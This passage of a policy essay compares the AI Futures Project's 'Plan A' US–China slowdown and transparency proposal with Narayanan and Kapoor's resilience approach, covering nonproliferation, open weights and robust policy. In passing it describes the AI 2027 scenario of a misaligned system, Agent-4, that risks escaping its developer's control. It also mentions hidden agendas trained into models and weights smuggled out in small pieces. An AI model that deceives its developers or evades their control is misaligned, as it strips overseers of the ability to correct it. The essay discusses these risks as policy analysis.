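By then the AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", had gone well beyond point 11. In July 2026 it published "AI 2040: Plan A", which mainly proposes an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. The plan includes what the group calls total research transparency. Kokotajlo told Axios that AI companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work (Axios' *First look*). Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

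In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo said that companies should publish nearly everything about how they train models and what is going on in their research clusters. This would not extend to serving customers, whose data would stay private. Under the plan, anyone could read the code and the records of experiments, and could buy computing time to run their own experiments on the newest models, as the companies' researchers do. Nobody, including company employees, could look at the weights directly.

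To make the weights hard to steal, the plan caps the information leaving each research site at about one megabyte per second. Copying out two terabytes of weights would use the whole connection for 23 days, and somebody should notice because everything that leaves would also go into a public record. A patient thief could still hide small pieces of the weights among ordinary reports, so this protection depends on people watching the record.

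The group argues for publishing the evidence to everyone, not just to government auditors, mostly because the officials who write the rules would otherwise have to rely on experts employed by the companies they regulate. If the evidence were public, rival companies and academics could point out mistakes. Publishing it would also make it harder for a company to train a hidden loyalty into a model that a government or army might come to depend on.

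Cotra discussed the proposal on the blog Planned Obsolescence and liked it for practical reasons. She had just helped run METR's study of the risk that AI companies lose control of their models. METR had to show in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish was connected to that risk, so it could ask only about dangers it had already thought of. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read (all four companies said no), but it couldn't ask for a detailed description of how the company trained the model. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a handful of people at METR could see everything and discuss it.

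A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked. In another exercise, a single METR employee tested a company's defences from inside and spent three weeks trying not to give anything away in meetings with his own manager. Cotra thinks total transparency would let scientists discuss the evidence with anyone from the first day and, once they agreed that a practice was dangerous, see for themselves whether a company was doing it.

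But she doubts full transparency will happen. The American government would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and give away much of the country's lead over China. She expects a more limited system of outside auditors, and is especially keen on placing them inside the companies. She thinks that could achieve a lot, though anything less than full transparency would make it harder to know whether to trust the systems.

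AI 2027 treats the loss of trade secrets as partly intended, because a company that has to share each discovery immediately has less reason to race for the next one. This argument probably overstates the effect, since a company with more chips and a few weeks' head start could still profit from a discovery that everyone can read about.

The security objection is harder to answer. Even without access to the weights, a hostile government could use the published training methods in a secret project or to improve models whose weights are already public. The AI Futures Project's very rough guess is that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, compared with 47 percent if auditors and researchers worked inside a security boundary and published redacted reports. By that estimate, almost half would leak even under the stricter option, so full publication weakens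 security less than it first seems to. But the group admits that its members are not security experts, and the comparison depends entirely on how well a closed site could keep its secrets. The group accepts the extra leakage because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects.

Total transparency could discourage some safety research. A company that found deception when testing its model would have to disclose it publicly, so it might prefer not to run the test. Under the present system, it can at least investigate quietly and fix the problem.

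For the near term, the AI Futures Project recommends a more modest measure, a limit on how far the models that companies use internally can get ahead of the ones they release. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical response to the plan, welcomes that limit. Its author also likes the aim of letting outsiders understand how companies train AI, but is unsure about the plan's way of doing it. The limit would not expose trade secrets, and it would give everyone a more accurate idea of what AI can do. But it could push companies to release powerful models before they are ready, or to stop using them for safety work until release.

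Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have taken a position on total research transparency. In their November post, Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who treat slowing AI's capabilities as the main way to keep society safe, which suggests that they would reject the slowdown at the centre of the plan. But research transparency would let universities and smaller companies study the newest methods and build on them, which fits their preference for spreading power widely. The plan would also keep the weights of the best models locked away, which they would probably find much harder to accept.

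## Why do they split over nonproliferation?

The proposal to lock away the weights of the best models is part of a debate that Kapoor and colleagues leave out of their joint statement. They take no position on slowing AI development, licensing powerful models, controlling exports of AI chips or restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They don't explain why, but they would have found little to agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected most such restrictions in April 2025, and the AI Futures Project has since proposed stricter restrictions than any government has adopted.

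Nonproliferation policies limit who can build, obtain or use powerful AI. The term comes from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient enough to cope with an attack from anyone.

### Two defences against the same attack

Suppose a new AI model can find flaws in the software that runs a city's water pumps. Under a policy of nonproliferation, the government tries to keep the model away from criminals. It might stop the developer from releasing the model, forbid anyone to publish the weights of a similar model, or keep the chips needed to train one out of hostile countries. A government that favors resilience assumes criminals will get such a model sooner or later. It helps the water company search its own software with the same kind of AI, pays outsiders who report flaws, and makes sure engineers can run the pumps by hand.

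The choice is similar for biological weapons. Nonproliferation would keep the public away from a model that can explain how to make a dangerous virus. But someone with the explanation still has to buy materials, get into a laboratory and master techniques that are hard to learn from text. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to act on those later steps. Companies that make DNA to order could screen orders better, officials could track dangerous materials, and trusted experts could look for gaps by trying to make something dangerous with AI's help. These measures would also work against attackers who don't use AI.

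A country can pursue both nonproliferation and resilience. In point 10, the signatories already lean a little towards resilience because they think AI can help defenders. The two groups disagree about how much restriction to add.

### The case against restriction

In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that restricting AI creates dangers of its own. If only a few companies may offer powerful models, those companies gain power over everyone who depends on them. Thousands of products would also run on the same few models, so an attacker who found a weakness in one model could exploit it in every product built on that model. And a country that relied on keeping AI scarce would have few other defenses if someone leaked or stole a model.

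The 2026 essay is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of AI's economic effects but thought its dangers justified "extraordinary" government action. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a measure is more extraordinary the more it:

- restricts people because of predicted harm, especially when a less restrictive measure could deal with it;
- burdens people who would not cause the harm themselves, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse; and
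- bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

"AI as Normal Technology" doesn't rule such measures out, but it calls for a stronger justification for each of these features that applies. One of them, burdening people who aren't responsible for the harm, fits misuse much better than it fits the main danger in "AI 2027". If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write emails, the fraudster is responsible, so restricting the chatbot burdens other people. But if a company's own AI escapes and does damage, the company is responsible, and restricting the company is no more unusual in this respect than restricting a chemical plant.

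Kapoor and Narayanan also reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation has required international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It worked to some extent because the enriched uranium needed for a bomb is very hard to get. They think AI has no such physical bottleneck, since the main techniques are widely known and a rival state can match the best models within months.

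They therefore expect mild restrictions to fail and lead to harsher ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open-weight models and even online access to companies' models. It would then need a licensing system to decide which models anyone could release. They ask supporters of restriction where they would stop, and whether, for example, they would limit the movement of AI researchers between countries. Their examples of worrying state control included the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The later export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could be another example.

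They take some of their evidence from history. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online, though the version that passed was much narrower. The American government also put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. These examples show that governments can overreact to new technology, but encryption turned out to help ordinary people far more than criminals, and nobody yet knows whether the same will be true of AI.

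The best evidence for resilience in "AI as Normal Technology" comes from fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of strange inputs to see what breaks it. For years, fuzzers have been far better than people at finding certain flaws, and anyone can download them. Software became safer anyway, because defenders used them too and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. But a fuzzer only finds flaws, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face also planned and carried out the break-in.

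Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk during the transition, and they recall that 15-year-olds took down leading shopping sites and search engines in the early years of the internet. They also admit that the American government has done little about resilience. A president can restrict a handful of companies without Congress, so restriction looks attractive even when it works less well than resilience.

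### How much time does restriction buy?

Suppose the leading company finishes a model on 1 January that can hack into power stations, and the best open-weight models are four months behind. A government that keeps this model off the market but does nothing about other developers keeps the ability from criminals only until about 1 May. In general, restricting only the leading developers delays criminals' access by at most about as long as open models trail behind.

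A few months can still be very useful to a defender who moves quickly. Suppose a power company needs ten months to fix its weaknesses and can start using the new model the day it is finished. Without any restriction, criminals have all ten months in which to attack. If the restriction delays their access to the model by four months, they have six. If the company had enough money and staff to finish in three months, it would be ready before the criminals got the model.

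Restriction is more useful when society is more resilient, so restriction and resilience conflict less than they appear to in the debate. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this, writing that testing models before release, if "done well", could give defenders more time to prepare.

They say the lag is "at most a few months", but cite no measurement. One critic of the AI Futures Project, who also opposes restrictions on open models, put America's lead over China at perhaps eight months in 2026. That lead measures nearly the same gap, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. With a lag of eight months, the power company above would be exposed for only two months. Both figures are rough, and an open model may match a leading model's test scores while doing much worse on long, messy tasks.

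The calculation also assumes that the lag stays the same after the government steps in, but it might grow. Developers can train a model partly on the answers of a better one, so if the government took the best models off the market, developers who learn from them would probably fall further behind.

AI that speeds up AI research could change the lag far more. Kokotajlo expects a superhuman AI researcher to speed up progress 25-fold. A rival working at the ordinary pace would then need more than six years to match three months of the leader's progress. Today's short lag is evidence about a world in which no company has such a system. If one did, the AI 2027 authors would worry much less about open models than about the leading company.

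This fits Alexander's July 2025 reply for the AI Futures Project. He said his side mainly wanted rules for AI companies and treaties between countries, and was not asking for a ban on open models alone.

### Plan A

The group published a detailed version of such a treaty a year later in *AI 2040*. It is again a story, but this time its writers recommend what happens in it. The United States and China use the treaty to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen told Axios that development would then take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

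Alexander wrote some of the text but is not listed as an author. Speaking only for himself, he explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). It is meant to work even if each country expects the other to cheat:

1. The two countries take joint control of new AI chips. Only a few companies can design them, such as Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few factories can make them. All of these are in the United States, in China, or in places that one of the two can pressure.
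2. They find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that are too big to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could locate 98.5 percent.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that both countries' inspectors can enter. Equipment there shows each side what the other is doing. Alexander thinks this equipment would take one to two years to get ready.
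4. They agree on a ceiling for what AI may be able to do, and both raise it at the same time.

Plan A tries to get around the *m*-month limit by restricting followers as well as leaders. A developer who is eight months behind also needs many chips to train a powerful model, and the deal covers nearly all of them. Chips would be the physical bottleneck, as enriched uranium is in nuclear nonproliferation. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their essay before Plan A came out. Plan A most directly challenges their claim that AI has no such bottleneck.

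In the story, companies resume training new models after a halt of about six months in 2029. They stop in the mid-2030s, when the models are about as capable as the best human experts. The group thinks people can still control such systems if they keep them in closely guarded data centres, and can put them to work on the alignment problem. Alexander expects these systems to make the economy grow by double-digit and even triple-digit percentages a year, so he considers the "slow" path much faster than most economists predict. Around 2040, once people are very sure that AI is aligned, they give it the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons.

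Alexander also thinks the deal can't go on for too long. Treaties break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years, and a hidden project could slowly catch up. The group calculates that China would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion if it hid 1.5 percent of its chips and used them to build the most dangerous AI it could.

The group expects a hidden project to be slow because it would have far less computing power than the open ones. In one version of the story, the hidden project has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million, and about half of that is used for AI research, so the open projects would have roughly 200 times as much computing power for research. But the hidden project would also learn from everyone else's discoveries, and the size of that head start is a guess.

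### Cheaper training would break the deal

The plan works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of chips. Alexander concedes that once somebody can train it on a university department's computers, a deal that doesn't depend on trust becomes impossible, because anyone could hide a few machines. Kapoor and Narayanan had already argued against nonproliferation on the same grounds. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warn that one breakthrough in cheaper training could destabilise a world that relied on nonproliferation, and that the damage would be worse if nobody had invested in resilience.

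Even steady progress would eventually make a given model trainable on far fewer chips. If the number of chips needed fell by half every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in ten years. If it fell by two-thirds every year, it would reach that level in a little over six. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen like that, so Kapoor and Narayanan's contrast between AI and nuclear weapons still partly holds, even if chips are a real bottleneck today.

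The plan would slow the discovery of better training methods and get most of AI's progress from adding chips. In a discussion of the plan, the AI Futures Project calls progress from added chips safer because a government can undo it by switching off or destroying data centres, but can't make people forget an idea. The plan also places data centres where the other country could destroy them, so that each side has something to lose if the deal collapses.

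That answer is in tension with the group's wish for near-total research transparency, which would also give hidden projects every new method. The group expects this transparency to weaken the race for new methods, but one participant in the discussion reports that Romeo Dean, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has since said on a podcast that this effect would have to come mostly from regulation.

Another participant doubted that regulators could do it, and described how they might fail. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its AI more pleasant to use, and India's lenient regulator approves it. Academics notice that the AI also seems smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined out of concern that a data centre in the ocean is harming fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the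 method. Months later, the president would have to threaten other leaders over an obscure safety score, but has no time to do so. The participant guessed that governments could slow the discovery of new methods by half at most.

This critic would prefer to destroy the chip factories and the machines that equip them, because governments are better at controlling objects than ideas. Even if the treaty failed, rebuilding the industry would take perhaps 10 to 20 years. One of the plan's authors said the idea was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but added that a hidden project with 100,000 chips could become far more dangerous if few other chips existed.

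Other critics think even Plan A's limits on research are too weak. One wants governments to restrict the publication of new methods, as the United States has done with research on radar and nuclear weapons. The group replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. So people who share the group's fears disagree about whether to publish AI research or classify it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about escalating controls seems plausible.

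### Would China sign?

Alexander thinks China might agree to a deal because it is behind, and an enforced tie is better than losing. He also expects China to share some of America's fears about losing control of AI.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, answers that sharing a fear is not enough to produce an agreement. The United States and China would still have to decide who keeps the lead, who sets the ceiling and who inspects buildings connected to the military. He thinks the plan avoids this problem by giving China much of what it would want. That makes it harder to explain why the United States, which is ahead, would sign.

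China may also not believe in the danger. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of Congress in April that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI as a general-purpose technology across many industries, not to reach AGI. That is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI. A government that holds it has little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres to prevent an intelligence explosion. The plan's authors expect China to change its mind as AI improves and the United States stays ahead, but a lead of eight months might not be enough to persuade it.

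Even if China were willing, it would want to know how the two countries would settle disputes. Another critic complained that the plan has a detailed account of how each could destroy the other's chips, but little about how they would decide whether a particular experiment was too dangerous. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a dangerous training run may look like a safe one, and experts could argue for weeks about which it was.

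Kokotajlo and his coauthors give their plan, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

### Open-weight models

Plan A bans publishing the weights of advanced models, although the group wants companies to publish nearly everything else. It gives its reasons in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a critic who works at an AI company. A finished model usually refuses to help with a crime, but anyone who has its weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing. Someone who has only the published code must pay to train a new model from scratch. The group also thinks that code and training data reveal more than weights do about whether a company has given its model a hidden agenda, because nobody can yet interpret weights well.

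The point about cost is convincing, but the one about inspection is less so. A commenter who works with interpretability methods would rather have the weights, since most of those methods need them. One author then admitted that the reply was overstated, because most of the training data would stay secret too.

Supporters of open weights care about more than inspection. In an August letter supporting them, Microsoft (2026) argues that open-weight models make advanced AI more widely available and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. That is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for diffusion, although Microsoft also sells the computing power many businesses would use to run such models. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' records to an AI company, and no company can take the model away.

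*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a middle course, with open weights where the risks are manageable and public investment in monitoring and responding to misuse. Both groups could probably accept that recommendation and still disagree about every important model, because they disagree about which risks are manageable.

The AI Futures Project is less committed to its ban than Plan A suggests. When a critic objected that people would lose a private way of using AI, one of the authors replied that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban. The author accepted that terrorists would then probably use open models to engineer pandemics eventually, but thought the plan's measures to strengthen society's defences in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes. Here the project is relying on resilience against the threat that people most often give as a reason for restriction.

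### Who would end up with the power?

Both groups worry that AI will give too much power to too few people, but they disagree about what would cause this. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that licensing would protect a few large companies and permanently expand the government's authority over what people may build and publish. The AI Futures Project fears that, without a deal, one company or government will get far ahead of everyone else. It therefore wants many companies in several countries near the frontier, and says that slowing down and sharing research would help them catch up.

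Krier objects that the worst abuses of the past usually came from states, not businesses, and that Plan A hands governments the tools for repression. Inspectors would have devices on the networks of the data centres where most AI use would take place. Another critic reads the plan as allowing AI services that promise to keep no record of what users ask only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, compared with 100 billion for other services. If people come to use AI for most of their work, the inspectors' devices could let a government watch most of the economy.

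The group answers that the American government already has this power. A president can take control of companies' production under the Defense Production Act, or block a model with export controls, without showing the public any evidence. Under Plan A, the public and other governments would at least see what was happening. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan mention the same law as an example of how easily a president can act alone.

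A commenter pointed out that using these powers today reduces a president's political support, and that the government can lose in court. Permanent access to the data centres would remove some of those obstacles. Transparency would help only if citizens could act on what they saw, which is difficult in China and would depend on the courts and Congress in the United States.

Each side also assumes a better government than the United States has. Kapoor and Narayanan's version of resilience needs a Congress that can pass laws and agencies that work well together. Plan A stipulates that America makes only good decisions. Resilience is more realistic, because a government can protect one hospital at a time and get some benefit from each, while a treaty that covered only half the world's chips would achieve very little.

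### The measures one by one

The two groups are close on chip export controls, probably the best-known form of AI nonproliferation. Kapoor and Narayanan call them a "modest" intervention on which reasonable people can disagree, though they doubt that the controls do much to prevent misuse. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post that most of the AI Futures Project's staff tentatively agree with, is "very uncertain" whether they are good or bad. The controls could lengthen America's lead, giving it time it could partly spend on safety. But they also encourage smuggling, which makes chips harder to track for a later deal, and push China to build its own chip industry. Marsh is more interested in selling China chips with built-in ways to verify their location or use.

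Marsh is much more confident about a registry that records who owns the world's AI chips and where they are. The United States could start one alone, with help from its intelligence agencies. A registry doesn't stop anyone from building or publishing anything, so it is arguably closer to the government expertise that both groups ask for in point 9 than to a ban. Kapoor and Narayanan might still object to how a government could later use it.

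Staged release, in which defenders get a model before the public does, is already American policy to some extent. Executive Order 14409 sets up a classified process for assessing how good AI models are at hacking, and has the government work with industry to choose "trusted partners" for early access. A policy proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) calls for independent assessment and published criteria for choosing partners, because agencies now handle both internally. The choice of partners matters for resilience because, if most partners are large technology companies, the schools and hospitals that Kapoor and Narayanan worry about will get no head start.

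Neither Narayanan nor Kapoor appears to have responded directly to Plan A, so the table relies on what they have written about restrictions in general.

| Measure | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Modest, but weak against misuse | Staff disagree about whether they help |
| Early access for defenders | Useful if done well, but buys only months | Plan A gives everyone access to models below a shared ceiling |
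| Licences for new models | Opposed | Plan A sets a ceiling and bans the most dangerous research |
| Open-weight models | Opposed to restrictions | Plan A bans advanced ones, though an author says it could do without the ban |
| US–China slowdown | Expect any AI nonproliferation regime to erode | The centre of Plan A |
| Resilience | The main defence | One part of Plan A |

The two sides disagree most about licensing and the slowdown, largely because their forecasts differ. In the comments on the reply to Krier, one of the plan's authors wrote that its policies make sense only if AI can become much smarter than people. Alexander similarly writes in Astral Codex Ten that if AI is merely on track to produce a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something closer to that, and they think a ceiling on AI would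 deprive people of useful technology while protecting them from very little.

But the forecasts explain only part of the split. The critic who feared surveillance expects very powerful AI and still wants open weights, because whoever controls such AI could control nearly everything else. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about superintelligence could still want to keep a model that helps with bioweapons off the internet for eight months, if laboratories and DNA companies used the time to prepare.

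## Would the shared measures be enough if either group is right?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect licensing to do harm, while the AI 2027 authors want something much stricter. The joint statement in Asterisk avoids such measures and recommends actions that its signatories consider "sensible in any possible future world". But a measure can meet that standard and still be too weak in every one of those futures.

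### Robust policies and compromises

A robust policy helps, or at least does no harm, in each of several possible futures. A compromise gives each side part of what it wants, and it can fail in all of them. Suppose one adviser wants companies to be free to publish the weights of their best models, another wants a ban, and the minister settles on a six-month wait before release. If AI turns out to be normal, the wait holds up researchers and small companies for little benefit. If AI is as dangerous as AI 2027 warns, criminals still get the model six months later, and the wait helps only if defenders use the time. By contrast, hiring engineers who can tell the minister what the model can do would be useful in either case.

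In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that compromise is unlikely to work because the two dangers call for opposite remedies. Containing a superintelligence would mean concentrating control over AI. They worry more about people and companies using AI for their own ends, which calls for spreading power widely.

"AI as Normal Technology" also rejects the usual cost-benefit calculation, in which a 10 percent chance of $100 billion in damage counts as a loss of $10 billion. Insurers can calculate this way for car accidents because they have records of so many, and poker players can because the rules fix the odds. Nobody has a comparable record or model for AI catastrophes, so the probabilities are forecasters' personal judgements, which often differ by factors of ten or more. The calculation also can't determine how much weight to give a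 loss of freedom.

Narayanan and Kapoor instead want governments to prefer policies that people with very different values can accept, and to avoid restricting freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want policies that will help, or at least do no harm, even if their main assumptions are wrong. They also want governments to try to reduce uncertainty. For example, researchers know very little about how criminals use AI, and existing incident databases rely on news reports. A government could pay for better research on this whatever it believed about superintelligence.

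Planners in other fields use a formal version of this approach called Robust Decision Making. As *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* describes it, they generate thousands of scenarios and look for policies that do well in almost all of them, without estimating how likely each one is. They also plan how to adapt the policy as events unfold. But probabilities still influence which scenarios they include. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a one-in-a-million chance will probably leave it out, and could then judge a policy robust even though it would make an intelligence explosion more dangerous.

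Narayanan and Kapoor divide policies for resilience into four groups and say that three of them would help however AI develops. These three protect the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets; build technical and institutional capacity; and prepare direct defences, such as early warning systems. The fourth group includes open model releases and competition among regulators. They admit that these policies might make a superintelligence harder to control, but recommend pursuing them cautiously while preparing to change course. A government can merge its regulators again, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so open releases are hard to justify by Narayanan and Kapoor's own standard of robustness.

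### The AI 2027 authors' test

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, uses a different test. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone proposing a policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interests.

The AI Futures Project's example is a law that makes AI companies pay for the damage their models cause. In *AI 2027*, the company OpenBrain uses a system called Agent-4 to speed up its research 50-fold without being sure that the system is aligned. DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is two months behind. If OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, it may lose control of the system. If it shuts Agent-4 down, DeepCent takes the lead. The law may have stopped some risky releases earlier, but it doesn't help with this choice. The project accepts that liability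 could still be useful as part of a larger package, or if the main danger is misuse.

The test can also show that a position is only a slogan. Someone who wants America to "beat China" has to say what America would do with a year's lead, and many have no answer. The group found a gap in its own plan, too. It wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet. So it added a crash programme earlier in the story to build that technology.

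In the comments on the AI Futures Project blog, one reader objected that governments often don't follow their incentives, especially under President Trump. A member of the group replied that a plan may rely on a leader acting irrationally if its author gives a good reason to expect this. Another commenter complained that scenarios rest on the unstated assumption that somebody has the authority to pause AI development and enforce the pause. That complaint is harder to answer and matters a great deal for the joint statement.

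A detailed story can also make its writer overconfident, because people tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily imagine it. The AI Futures Project therefore also wants policies to work in many other plausible scenarios. Plan A does well on the project's own test, which is whether a policy would solve the problem if the writer's forecast is right. It does badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's test, which is how much harm a policy would do if the forecast is wrong, because it makes sense only if AI can become much smarter than people.

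### Five measures in two futures

The table applies both tests to five measures from the joint statement. It leaves out the diffusion of AI through the economy, which is mainly a way to get AI's benefits.

| Measure | Main cost | If AI stays normal | If *AI 2027* is roughly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on alignment and control | Money and scarce researchers | Makes AI more reliable and easier to supervise, but doesn't stop people from using it to do harm | Could provide the protection that matters most, but may come too late |
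| No autonomous control of critical systems | Slower and more expensive operations; a crude rule would also block harmless uses | Prevents some of the worst accidents, but not unfair decisions about jobs or benefits | Limits early damage, but not the power an AI gains by doing its developer's research |
| Disclosure, audits, and protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers | Staff time and the risk of leaking secrets | Exposes careless developers, but doesn't repair the systems that criminals attack | May reveal that a model is misaligned, but doesn't make anyone stop using it |
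| Government expertise | Salaries high enough to compete with AI companies | Leads to better rules and better-organised defences, but doesn't pay for the defences | Helps officials understand a warning, but gives them no power over a rival country |
| Fast information about progress inside companies | Lost trade secrets, and help for competitors | Warns hospitals and others about new dangers, but doesn't make them act | Reveals an intelligence explosion while it is happening, but doesn't slow it |

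Several of these measures already appear in *AI 2027*, and they aren't enough to prevent disaster by themselves. In the story, a whistleblower leaks evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, and the press reports it. Government officials then join the company's leaders on a committee that has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The two endings diverge at that decision. In the bad ending, the committee knows about the danger but keeps using the system because it is afraid of losing to China.

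The measures would also need to work much faster than they do now. If research ran at 50 times its normal speed, a company could make about five months of ordinary progress in the 72 hours that New York allows for reporting a critical incident. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, long enough for OpenBrain to make more than ten years of ordinary progress. If OpenBrain stopped to wait for the results, DeepCent could catch up.

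In an *AI 2027* future, the shared measures would be useful but nowhere near enough. They would help people learn about the danger, but wouldn't give anyone the authority to stop both companies. Any serious attempt to stop them would still need these measures, because a treaty requires experts who understand the technology and inspectors who can see inside the companies.

The measures would also fall short if AI stays normal, for a different reason. Suppose that in 2031 a state government uses AI to screen claims for disability benefits, and it wrongly rejects thousands of people because their forms are badly written. The model's developer has published an excellent safety framework, passed its audits and reported every incident the law covers. None of this helps the people whose claims were rejected. A ban on letting AI make "important decisions" might have helped them, but only the heading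 of point 7 goes that far.

Banning AI from the whole benefits system would be too broad. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the same office might use AI both to decide claims, which is risky, and to turn scanned forms into text, which mostly isn't. A sensible rule would have to distinguish between the two tasks, and the joint statement includes no guidance on how to do that.

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, harms such as entrenched discrimination, inequality and mass surveillance would matter far more than catastrophic risks if AI is a normal technology. Yet the joint statement contains nothing about protecting the press or workers, even though Narayanan and Kapoor hoped everyone could support policies to do both. Its measures deal reasonably well with careless AI developers, but do much less about companies and governments that do harm with models that work as intended.

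### Other searches for safe bets

Four months after the joint statement, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a similar attempt, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. In it, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI. The first is a way for people to live alongside AI while keeping meaningful control over their lives. The second is a global security architecture that keeps competing powers stable enough to build the first.

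This fills the largest gap in the joint statement, which has no point on international cooperation. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a note introducing the report to Chinese readers, Yuan (2026) was most struck by the report's claim that the United States and China share a limited interest, since neither wants to lose the ability to decide its own fate. Yuan works at Fudan University in Shanghai, so at least one reader in China is sympathetic to the idea. But a shared interest doesn't settle who inspects whose data centres, and "global security architecture" would need a lot more detail to pass the AI 2027 authors' test. Predd and colleagues do want the debate to move on to concrete strategies.

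Governments and researchers have also looked for policies that would be useful across different futures. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* gives British officials five futures to test their policies against. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) compare six possible strategies and end with several "no-regret" steps. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together two members of Congress and a group of experts to look for such steps against misuse, proliferation and loss of control.

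The most systematic attempt to compare policies across different futures is *AI Preparedness*, by the European think tank CFG. CFG started with more than forty policies and judged how each would perform in five futures. In *Plateau*, progress slows, and in *Takeoff*, AI automates its own improvement. In the three futures between them, a few large companies dominate, the United States and China race each other, or a serious incident or strong evidence of danger leads to diplomacy. CFG also considered how urgent and politically realistic each policy was, and kept twenty.

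Several of CFG's twenty recommendations closely match the joint statement. CFG wants governments to hire AI experts at salaries close to what companies pay, fund basic safety research, and use AI to defend critical infrastructure against hackers. But it also recommends easier access to capital and more computing power, because it aims to strengthen Europe as well as make AI safer. CFG judges that a unified capital market would do well in all five futures, though it would be less urgent if progress slows.

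CFG favoured robust and realistic options over those that suit only one scenario or would be politically difficult. This is a reasonable way to choose first steps, but it excludes most measures that would be needed only in the worst future. If an enforced halt were essential in *Takeoff* but harmful in *Plateau*, it would be left off the list. The joint statement has the same limitation, because each group could veto anything that looked harmful in the future it expected.

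### Is the agreement cheap?

Hardly anyone seems to have published a response to the joint statement, apart from a few friendly comments underneath it. The obvious criticism is that the two groups agree only because the wording is so general. The AI Futures Project uses the term "applause lights" for proposals that mostly appeal to values nobody opposes, and some of the statement's headings come close to that. For example, few people would oppose transparency or helping officials learn more about AI.

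One sign that a proposal makes real demands is that someone with power has fought it. Independent audits pass this test, since their opponents got them dropped from California's law. Point 11 also makes a real demand, because companies could lose valuable secrets.

The criticism is stronger against the points on government expertise and research, which don't include a budget. A government could hire three specialists and say that it followed the advice. The statement also doesn't specify what should happen when an auditor decides that a model is unsafe. Narayanan and Kapoor might want the developer to fix it and customers to be careful, while AI 2027 might favor switching it off. Both groups could agree on the audit without settling this because the wording is general.

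### Who is missing?

Unlike many people in the wider debate, the five signatories and Carlini all accept that AI will be important and that governments should do something about it.

The AI safety researcher Krueger argues in *Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority* (2026) that other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. Someone who wants to halt AI development could support almost every measure in the statement and still think it fails to address the main danger.

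People who oppose regulation have the opposite complaint. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that some critics of California's failed 2024 bill were companies protecting their own interests, but others were scholars and advocates of progress, many of whom thought the government was overstepping its legitimate authority based on dangers it hadn't convincingly shown. They might accept more expertise in government and still object to compulsory audits. The statement also leaves out most of the harms that concern people who study discrimination or working conditions.

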